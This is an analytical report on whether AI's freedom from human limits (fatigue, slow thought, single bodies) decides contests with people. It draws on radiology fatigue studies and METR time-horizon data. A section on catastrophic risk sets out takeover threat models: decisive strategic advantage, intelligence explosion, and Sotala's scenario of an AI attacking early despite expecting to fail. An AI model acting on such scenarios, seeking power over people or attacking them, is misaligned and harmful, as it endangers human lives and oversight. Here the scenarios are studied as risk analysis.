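# Whether general reasoning frees AI from the limits of human experts, and what that means for contests between them

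## What the claim says and what it assumes

A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system able to reason across all fields escapes the limits of human experts, and so wins any contest with them. Suppose a programmer and an AI system have each spent ten hours on a hard scheduling problem, looking for the order of jobs that gets a warehouse's parcels out soonest. (The Japanese site AtCoder has run ten-hour programming contests with people and AI on the same task.) The programmer is tired, knows this kind of problem well but the neighbouring mathematics less well, and can follow up only one idea at a time. As the argument is usually told, the AI works as well in its tenth hour as in its first, has tested thousands of schedules to her few dozen, and can draw on any branch of mathematics that helps. The claim is that this difference between AI and human experts holds everywhere.

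The claim combines two others, one about whether general reasoning frees AI from the limits of human experts and one about who wins contests between them. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

In this report, *general reasoning* is the ability to work out answers and plans in many unrelated fields, including for unfamiliar problems, without being built for each field. A *human constraint* is a limit on an expert's performance that comes from having a human brain and body, such as fatigue, slow thought, a single body or a short working life. Not knowing something that nobody has discovered yet doesn't count, because it would limit a machine just as much. A *contest* is a situation in which one side's success comes at the other's expense, from a timed competition to a struggle for control.

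Much of what people want from AI falls outside that last definition. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so do the people she cures. Outperforming every oncologist would not by itself give an AI power over anyone.

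### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs the following:

1. Fatigue, slow thought, a single body and narrow training hold human experts back.
2. A general reasoner is free of these limits.
3. It has no limits of its own that cost as much.
4. These limits, rather than resources, position or luck, decide contests.
5. The human side fights unaided.

Conclusion: the AI wins any contest.

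The list is a reconstruction, and few people would state the claim this bluntly. It is useful because a reader can reject one item and keep the rest.

Premise 1, about what holds experts back, has good support. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to limited time, computation and communication. A person learns from well under a million hours of experience, thinks with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into another. Machines need not have these limits. Griffiths gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which trained on over 400 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). He estimates that someone speaking without pause would need more than 5,000 years to produce that many words.

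His list differs slightly from the one in the premise because it leaves out fatigue. Narrow training does follow from his list, since nobody can learn every field in one lifetime or absorb everything a colleague has learned.

Griffiths also thinks the limits have benefits. People had to learn from few examples, so they became good at it. One brain cannot compute everything, so people break problems into subgoals and reuse partial solutions. His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. A large computer analysis established that every scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves and use a method that fits in a short booklet, which takes far less memory and effort to store and use than the table. So "hold back" fairly describes how the limits affect people's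 output, but it is somewhat unfair because it leaves out what people gain from them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection to premise 1 in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They deny that biology sets the limit on human ability. Modern people differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. If they are right, looking at the programmer without her computer gives the wrong measure of her limits.

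According to premise 2, a general reasoner is free of the human limits, which presupposes that a general reasoner is possible. Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, where he holds that no mind, human or artificial, is fully general. The definition above requires only competence in many unrelated fields, so his doubt applies mainly to the words "all fields" in the claim. The bigger problem with premise 2 is that it conflates several ways of being free of a limit, which the next two subsections distinguish.

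Premise 3, that the AI has no comparably serious limits of its own, implicitly assumes that the AI has the necessary skill. A system without that skill gains nothing from being free of fatigue, so a lack of skill has to count as one of its limits.

Premise 4 looks like the weakest, at least for contests in general. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that speed is decisive in chess, where a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few other activities reward fast reactions or long, rapid chains of calculation. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. In other tasks, they argue, performance is limited by "irreducible error", the unpredictability inherent in the task, and trained people already perform close to that limit. In April 2025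 they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Later results have put both predictions in dispute. Even if both turn out wrong, that would show only that people were further from the limit in those two fields than Narayanan and Kapoor believed. Resources, position and luck could still decide contests in other fields.

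Premise 5, that the human side fights unaided, is hard to accept outside a tournament. Bales points out that people under attack from an AI system would use whatever AI they still controlled. Even weaker systems might narrow the gap, and if several powerful systems existed, people might ally with some against others. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and denies that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Chess is an awkward case for that stronger claim because, by the essay's own account, the person adds almost nothing to the team. But premise 5 still fails, because a player who copies an engine's moves will not lose for lack of speed, regardless of who deserves credit for the moves.

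### Three reasons a limit might not bind

If an AI system is free of some human constraint, there are at least three possible and largely unrelated explanations. Software running on electronic hardware may lack the weakness in question. The system may reason broadly enough to work in fields where a specialist would be lost. Or someone may have given it access and resources, such as a bank account, a laboratory, a fleet of machines, or permission to act.

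A pocket calculator has no general reasoning, yet it does its ten-thousandth multiplication as accurately as its first, and faster than any accountant. Electronic computers were fast and tireless decades before any system could discuss both contract law and protein chemistry. So whatever advantage an AI gets from not tiring does not come from its breadth.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes the reverse case, a brilliant person who cannot move. The physicist Stephen Hawking is trying to get his cat into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour as carefully as he likes, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, he can't make it. Cegłowski expects the objection that the example relies on Hawking's disability, and he answers that an AI would begin in much the same position, on a server, having to talk to people to get what it wants. He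 then replaces Hawking with Einstein, who could move but would have to resort to brute force, where his physics wouldn't help and the cat could put up a decent fight.

Cegłowski's cat examples show little more than that general reasoning doesn't by itself remove a physical limit. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and most cats do get to the vet in the end. Cegłowski also chose an opponent that can't be persuaded, bribed or hired, as people can. General reasoning can therefore help overcome a physical limit, but only through someone else's cooperation, and that person can refuse or be found out.

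This is why access and resources should be considered separately from reasoning. A program with the password to a company's accounts can do far more than the same program without it, though it reasons no better. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the longer essay, argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them merely by improving its own technical design.

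The claim credits general reasoning with overcoming all four limits in premise 1, but general reasoning directly addresses only narrow training. AI avoids fatigue and thinks faster because it is software, although the faster thought requires paying for computers. The limit of having a single body has two parts. Software can run as many copies, which also costs money, but having hands in the right place depends on access.

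### What "removes" could mean

The claim that AI removes a human limit is also ambiguous. It could mean that nothing like that limit affects the system at all, just as a calculator doesn't get tired.

Working a hundred times faster than a person might only loosen the limit, because a program still has finite computation and a large enough problem will use it up. Griffiths observes that with sufficient computation a system wouldn't need subgoals, because it could plan all the way to the final goal. He connects this with reports from experts at the board game Go who found some AI play alien because they could not identify the goals behind particular moves. But for most practical problems no one has that much computation, so a system still has to ration it, though less strictly than a person does.

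An AI system might exchange one limit for another. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, trained on many human lifetimes of simulated play. It wasn't limited by a human lifespan, but it needed an enormous amount of experience. That works well in Go, because a computer can generate as many games as its owners will pay for. But Griffiths names particle physics and cosmology as sciences where data are very limited, and there a system that needs a great deal of data may be at a disadvantage to a physicist who needs little. The same is true of software that has to adapt to a new user after a few interactions.

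Whether the limits are abolished, loosened or exchanged for others matters a good deal for the argument. Premise 2 reads as though all four were abolished. Loosening them would often be enough for the machine to win, as long as it reaches its remaining limit later than the person reaches theirs. An exchange doesn't show who would win until someone compares the old limit's drawbacks with the new one's, and premise 3 takes that comparison for granted. The result can differ between fields, or between a one-hour task and a one-month task in the same field.

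### Why the claim matters for catastrophic risk

The claim matters beyond programming contests because a version of it is part of the main arguments that AI could be catastrophic. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher calls that version the "decisive advantage thesis": future AI could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. He took the evidence from the researcher Kaj Sotala, who had catalogued the advantages of digital minds, much as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

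Danaher identifies two arguments that rely on the thesis. The first is the argument for an intelligence explosion. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it would design a better one, and so on. The thesis supports the assumption that a machine could surpass people this far. The second is what Danaher calls the doomsday argument. Its premises are that doom is likely to follow if something vastly more powerful than us has goals that contradict ours, and that any greater-than-human AI is likely to be that powerful and likely to have such goals. The conclusion is that doom is likely if anyone builds one. The thesis supports the premise about power. Without it, an AI with hostile goals poses a serious but familiar danger, about the same as a person with hostile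 goals.

Danaher sets out the thesis but does not fully endorse it. He thinks the advantages make a reasonably strong case, but adds that they must also be "of the right kind", meaning that they lead to an explosion or to doom. Never tiring of proofreading is a real advantage over human proofreaders, but it has not led to either. Premise 4 has to bridge the same gap between having an advantage and having one of the right kind. Danaher also criticises a step in Bostrom's defence of AI risk. In *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* (2015), he likens it to a move in the philosophy of religion, where sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that human beings are in no position to judge God's reasons.

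Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on the holder's surroundings. A technology that would have been enough to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from every later attack. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he calls the case for expecting that speculative.

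A weaker AI could still be dangerous. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that it is a mistake to focus on all-round superiority, because a system needs only the "crucial capabilities" for doing great damage. These might be social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and the system could be mediocre at everything else. He defines a *major strategic advantage* as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with ten million deaths as the threshold for a catastrophe. An AI could have such an advantage and still lose many contests with people, possibly including the final one. Sotala also describes circumstances in which a system would attack while expecting to fail. If it judged that a rival AI was about to act, it might prefer a small chance of success now to an even smaller one later, and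 the failed attack might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

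## Fatigue in human experts and its counterpart in AI systems

Of the four limits in premise 1, fatigue looks like the one that AI escapes most completely, since software doesn't flag by the tenth hour of work as the programmer does. But AI systems also go wrong on long tasks, and whether that counts as fatigue depends on the definition. Here, *fatigue* means a decline in performance with time spent working, at equal task difficulty, that rest reverses.

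The definition leaves out how anyone feels, so it can apply to a machine. It also separates fatigue from boredom, time pressure and task difficulty, which can resemble it. A bored radiologist misses things late in a shift, but an unusual case can revive her at once, without any rest. Time pressure lowers the quality of work from the first minute and stops doing so once the deadline passes. Task difficulty causes the most confusion in hospital records, because if the worst accidents come in at night, night staff will make more mistakes even when they are fresh. Lack of sleep is harder to separate from fatigue because rest cures both. But someone who starts a shift at midnight after a full day awake may perform badly from the first case, before the work could have tired her.

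### Radiologists at the end of the day

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are good subjects for research on fatigue because an experimenter can choose images with a known answer and have them read at different hours. Krupinski and colleagues did this with 40 readers, half radiologists and half residents (doctors still training in the specialty). According to *Fatigue in radiology*, the readers looked for fractures in 60 bone cases before a day of ordinary clinical work and again after one.

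The radiologists' accuracy fell from 0.885 in the morning to 0.852 in the evening. This measure, the "area under the curve", is the chance that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random image without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect reading 1. Out of a hundred such pairs, the radiologists put about 11 or 12 in the wrong order in the morning and about 15 in the evening. That is a real loss, but their evening performance was still far closer to their morning performance than to guessing.

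The readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain in the evening. The researchers did not directly relate those reports to accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the readers who felt most tired lost the most accuracy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that the readers' eyes focused less well at the end of the day, and that residents' detection of fractures fell more than that of qualified radiologists. Some of the effect may therefore come from the eyes rather than from thinking, and experience seems to protect against it. Krupinski and colleagues cite conflicting results from the 1970s and 1980s, when some researchers found that radiologists detected fewer lung nodules late in the day and others found no change.

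Hospital records offer much larger samples but less control over what the doctors were reading. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* covers one study in which radiologists' errors came on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Another study compared rates of major discrepancy, meaning a serious disagreement over what an image shows. For X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, the rate was 0.13% in daytime shifts and 0.14% overnight. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to one more serious disagreement in 10,000 examinations. The gap was wider for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, with a rate of 0.15% in daytime shifts and 0.23% overnight.

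Some hospitals found no night-time rise in discrepancies between trainees' reports and senior doctors' final reports. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 overnight examinations over three weeks. The two reports differed in 14.5% of them, and the rate did not vary significantly by hour (p = 0.37). With only 144 discrepancies spread across the hourly blocks, the study could easily have missed a modest rise.

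*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* is more informative because it offers reasons for its null result. The hospital corrected slightly fewer emergency reports at night than by day, though the difference wasn't significant. Night staff handled about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day. The hospital also forbids more than 12 consecutive hours of work, and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 after it. If those rules explain the result, it supports the idea that rest prevents fatigue.

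In a corrected passage of their 2023 study of fracture detection, Huhtanen and colleagues report no significantly higher error rate on evening or night shifts than on day shifts, although residents made more errors at night than in the morning or evening. They also report that 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 and 5 p.m., which they attribute to fatigue. That inference is weak unless we know what share of the images the doctors read in those two hours.

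Night work combines hours on the job with lost sleep. *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents* links traditional medical shifts of 24 to 36 hours to changes in mood, thinking and coordination, but such shifts have become rare in radiology, and their effects reflect staying awake at least as much as working. Krupinski's study of an ordinary working day is closer to the definition of fatigue. On that evidence, fatigue limits experts, as premise 1 requires, but one day's work doesn't reduce their performance much, and employers can reduce the loss with lighter workloads and rest. A loss of a few percentage points could still matter between closely matched rivals, as in the ten-hour AtCoder final of 2025, or to people who spend all day checking AI output.

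### What changes in a model during a long task

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A computer combines the input with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, so if someone sends the same question before and after a million others, the model assigns essentially the same probabilities both times. The answers may still differ, because the software usually picks among likely tokens at random. But the weights don't degrade with use, and a break between questions wouldn't improve them.

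The model's input does change during a task, though. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that works through a task in many steps. The surrounding software adds each action and its result to the *context*, the text the model reads before its next step. The context starts with little more than the instructions. A few hundred steps later it may also contain error messages, abandoned plans and the agent's own mistakes, which make the input worse even though the model's weights are the same.

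Long jobs fail more often than short ones even when an agent's accuracy stays constant, because they contain more steps at which to fail. This accumulation of errors is easy to mistake for a decline. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. It has an even chance of getting through 69 steps and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500, although it is as accurate at step 500 as at step 1. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% would extend the even chance to about 690 steps. The central point of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) is that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model completes.

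Sinha and colleagues also found something closer to fatigue. To test execution separately from reasoning, they gave models all the knowledge and the plan they needed for a task. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the context already contained their own earlier mistakes. With this effect, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*, the error rate per step rises, rather than errors simply accumulating at a constant rate. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so errors in the text make further errors more likely.

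Making the models larger did not reduce self-conditioning, but letting them "think" by writing out intermediate reasoning before answering did. It also let them complete much longer tasks in a single turn. So this weakness isn't fixed in language models the way the need for sleep is in people.

Agents can also fail in ways not obviously linked to the length of the record. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business that Backlund and Petersson (2025) built to be simple but long-running, every model tested had some runs that fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) stress that results varied greatly between runs and weren't clearly related to the limit on how much text a model can take in. The agents therefore don't seem to have failed simply because they ran out of room. An early mistake that led to more mistakes could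 produce this pattern, but so could several other things.

Models have become better at getting out of such loops. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues read samples of agents' failed attempts. They thought models had improved markedly at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had just failed. They still saw agents struggle with unclear feedback and with tasks that required looking for information.

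### Whether a fresh start works like rest

An agent's closest equivalent to rest is a new context. The operator discards the old record, keeps the weights and gives the agent its instructions again. If errors in the old record caused the decline, this removes them immediately, whereas a tired person needs hours of sleep to recover.

Clearing an agent's context also has a drawback that sleep doesn't. The programmer wakes up remembering which schedules she tried yesterday, whereas an agent with an empty context has to discover this again. Its operator can carry over a summary, but the summary may preserve the mistaken belief that misled the agent, and the more of the old record the operator keeps, the less of a fresh start the agent gets.

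METR runs each task several times from scratch, which gives some idea of how much a complete restart helps an AI agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third. Starting again could help only with the remaining tasks, on which the agent sometimes succeeded. A radiologist who misses a fracture because she is tired can find it the next morning, but fatigue doesn't explain why an agent fails a task on every fresh attempt.

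These are restarts of whole tasks, so they don't show how a clean context would affect an agent halfway through a task that had begun well. The direct equivalent of Krupinski's experiment would be to interrupt agents halfway through their tasks, give some of them a clean context and an accurate summary, and let the others carry on.

### A constant rate of failure

A simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord can be used to look for decline in existing data. It uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours are the human's working time, not the system's, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

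Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of success at a task of length *t* is

2^(−t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. The chance of success is one half at *t* = *h* and one quarter at *t* = 2*h*, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed. The chance of success is the same whether an hour's task is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces.

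Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. The same calculation gives about 0.15*h* for 90% reliability and 0.014*h* for 99%.

The model therefore yields a prediction that can be tested against METR's estimates. The table uses estimates for three of Anthropic's Claude models, the first two from METR's older set of tasks and the third from the newer set.

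| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The prediction is within the margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI model on which Ord tested the ratio, but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were generally a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model implies about a third.

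The Mythos row is the least reliable. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. There are only about 230 of them, and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so there are few that a very capable model is likely to fail. The Decoder quotes METR as calling results in this range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". The tasks could still show that a much more capable model was better, but METR doesn't consider the results robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolations.

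### Why the shortfall is not a measure of tiring

Fatigue would make an agent's 80% horizon longer, relative to its 50% horizon, than a constant failure rate predicts. An agent that tires does relatively well on short tasks and then collapses on long ones, so the two horizons lie close together. If the failure rate grew in proportion to the time worked, the 80% horizon would be about 0.57 of the 50% horizon, or 2 hours 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its estimated 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which is shorter than even a constant failure rate predicts, because it fails more often on short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest.

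Taken at face value, then, the numbers suggest that agents become more reliable as they go. Gus Hamilton (2026) drew roughly that conclusion in a blog post. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* to Ord's formula:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted the correction on 4 February 2026. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was convinced because *k* was below 1 for every AI model.

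Even this doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5. With a *k* of 0.6, which Ord considers typical, its 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes. Ord had expected its *k* to be unusually low and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those of other agents, though he suspected that the data for any individual model were too noisy to tell.

If failure rates fell within a task, a fresh start would be harmful, because it would return the agent to the beginning, where failure is most likely. But there is reason to doubt that the curves describe what happens within a task, because if their shape measured fatigue, it would imply that people tire less than software. Hamilton's estimate of *k* for people was 0.37, lower than for any leading AI model. In the human data that Ord examined, people succeeded at about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen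 to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

A better explanation is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, with a constant failure rate on each. Its half-life is 20 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks cause many failures even when they are short. On long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy kind, so the agent appears to have become more reliable.

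Ord described this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and the results for GPT-5 show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent always solves one two-hour task and never solves another, the two tasks aren't equally hard for it. A mixture of human experts with different abilities would bend the human curve in the same way.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 newer tasks was for AI and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The finding also suggests that, at least for short tasks, an agent won't fail more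 often just because a task takes people longer.

Measurement explains some of the remaining gap. A research note by Alexander Barry for METR (March 2026) found that leading models occasionally fail trivial tasks. METR's fitted curve allows almost no failures on such tasks, so these failures make the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When Barry counted every attempt at a task that takes a person under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

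The human times are also uncertain. METR usually takes the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded, typically from about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry thinks most individual times are within a factor of three of the true length and most estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might raise 80% horizons by around 20% and lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but he couldn't rule out that it would change neither.

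ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the estimated pace of progress is more robust than the individual horizons. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

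### What repeated runs add

Success curves alone cannot show whether agents get worse during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, if the tasks differ in suitable ways. All three are possible for many of METR's curves, which undercuts Hamilton's conclusion and Ord's revised one.

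Zhao addresses this with the repeated runs. If an agent attempts a one-hour task twice from scratch and its failure rate is constant, it is as likely to succeed both times as to succeed once at an equally demanding two-hour task, because either way it must work for two hours without failing. This holds even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mixture of difficulties is the same at both lengths. If double successes at one hour are more common than single successes at two hours, the failure rate must be higher in the second hour of a task than in the first.

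In METR's data, agents seem to repeat their successes more reliably than they extend them to longer tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. Averaged across the models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If failure rates were constant, it would be four times shorter.

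Zhao's own analysis found no good evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. In METR's older data, the results for all five leading models suggested that the rate rises. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, to guard against faults shared by runs launched together, the results still suggested a rise for three of the five leading models with enough data. When the analysis used only tasks that people had actually completed while being timed, the results suggested a rise for none of the ten models.

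Self-conditioning predicts a rise, which would be the closest thing to fatigue that anyone has found in METR's data. But Zhao points out that a two-hour task may instead be more than twice as demanding for an agent as a one-hour task, for instance because its parts depend on each other, without the agent getting any worse as it works. METR's tasks can't distinguish these two explanations because each task comes in only one length. To separate them, an experimenter would need to cut the same task off at several points and run each version repeatedly. The results also assume that separate runs are independent, and undetected dependence between them could produce a spurious rise. A machine counterpart to fatigue is plausible and has some support from controlled tests, but its size on realistic work is unknown.

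### RE-Bench and later measurements

RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, gave people and agents the same time limits, which time-horizon measurements don't do. Margondai and colleagues, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

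RE-Bench didn't test whether the reversal happened because agents tire faster than people. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so nobody worked through them in one stretch. Agents could also lose their lead without their scores falling, because people gained more from the additional time. The agents had started quickly and then found little more to improve.

Models have since become much better at these tasks. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks in its own collection, and Barry compared two Claude models on the four that Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.5 passed them 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed them 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. The tasks are public, so the model could have seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The two-to-one human lead is therefore a poor guide to current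 systems, although pass rates against a fixed standard don't show who would win a 32-hour rematch.

Results from actual research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, that rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. Here too, success falls more slowly with length than Ord's original model predicts, and differences between tasks are again a likely reason. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

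In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in messy real work. He argues that, at 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. The comparison is fair as a warning that METR's time horizons don't apply to every job. METR gives the same warning, and its January 2026 note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

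On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

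## Speed, copies and shared memory: what comes from being software

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists the advantages a digital mind could have. Bostrom gives a list of ten, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The two lists overlap heavily. Besides freedom from fatigue, both include faster thought, more work done in parallel, copying, editing, shared memory and direct transfer of skills between minds. Neither Sotala nor Bostrom had a digital mind to test, so their lists give reasons to expect these advantages but don't measure them.

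Hardly anything on the lists depends on general reasoning, as with the pocket calculator. Editing is a partial exception, because a system must understand a good deal to improve itself.

### How slow people are

Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and processors can communicate at the speed of light. Bostrom infers that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. A brain therefore has to do many things in parallel, and is badly suited to algorithms that need a long sequence of steps.

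The factor of ten million is a poor guide to how much faster a machine would think. The brain makes up for slow neurons by having tens of billions of them, and a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single token. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers. Whole tasks are a better basis for comparison, and METR found agents to be several times faster than people on them.

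Even a small difference in speed can add up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking every year, and he concludes that it would outcompete any slower mind with equal skills and resources. That condition matters because a slower rival with better information or more money might easily make up for the lost month.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how much information a person's behaviour carries. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. The typist slows down sharply when the text is a random string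 of characters, which suggests that the fingers aren't the main limit.

Other activities give similar results. One record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in nearly 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft works at about 10. Zheng and Meister also collected some higher figures, up to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The eyes and other senses take in around a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much.

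The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in *The New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Counting those would give a far higher rate, though he accepts the figure for conscious tasks. The choice of what to count is deliberate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not.

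A computer can copy the typist's manuscript in a fraction of a second without any reasoning, so composing text is a fairer test. A language model that wrote 100 tokens a second, at about four characters a token, would produce around 400 bits a second by the measure used for the typist, or 40 times her rate.

But a higher rate doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces only about 5 bits in that time, yet the game depends on which move the player chooses. The estimate describes a limit on how quickly people can turn decisions into results. That limit is a serious handicap in tasks that require a great many small decisions, but it matters little when a few good ones are enough.

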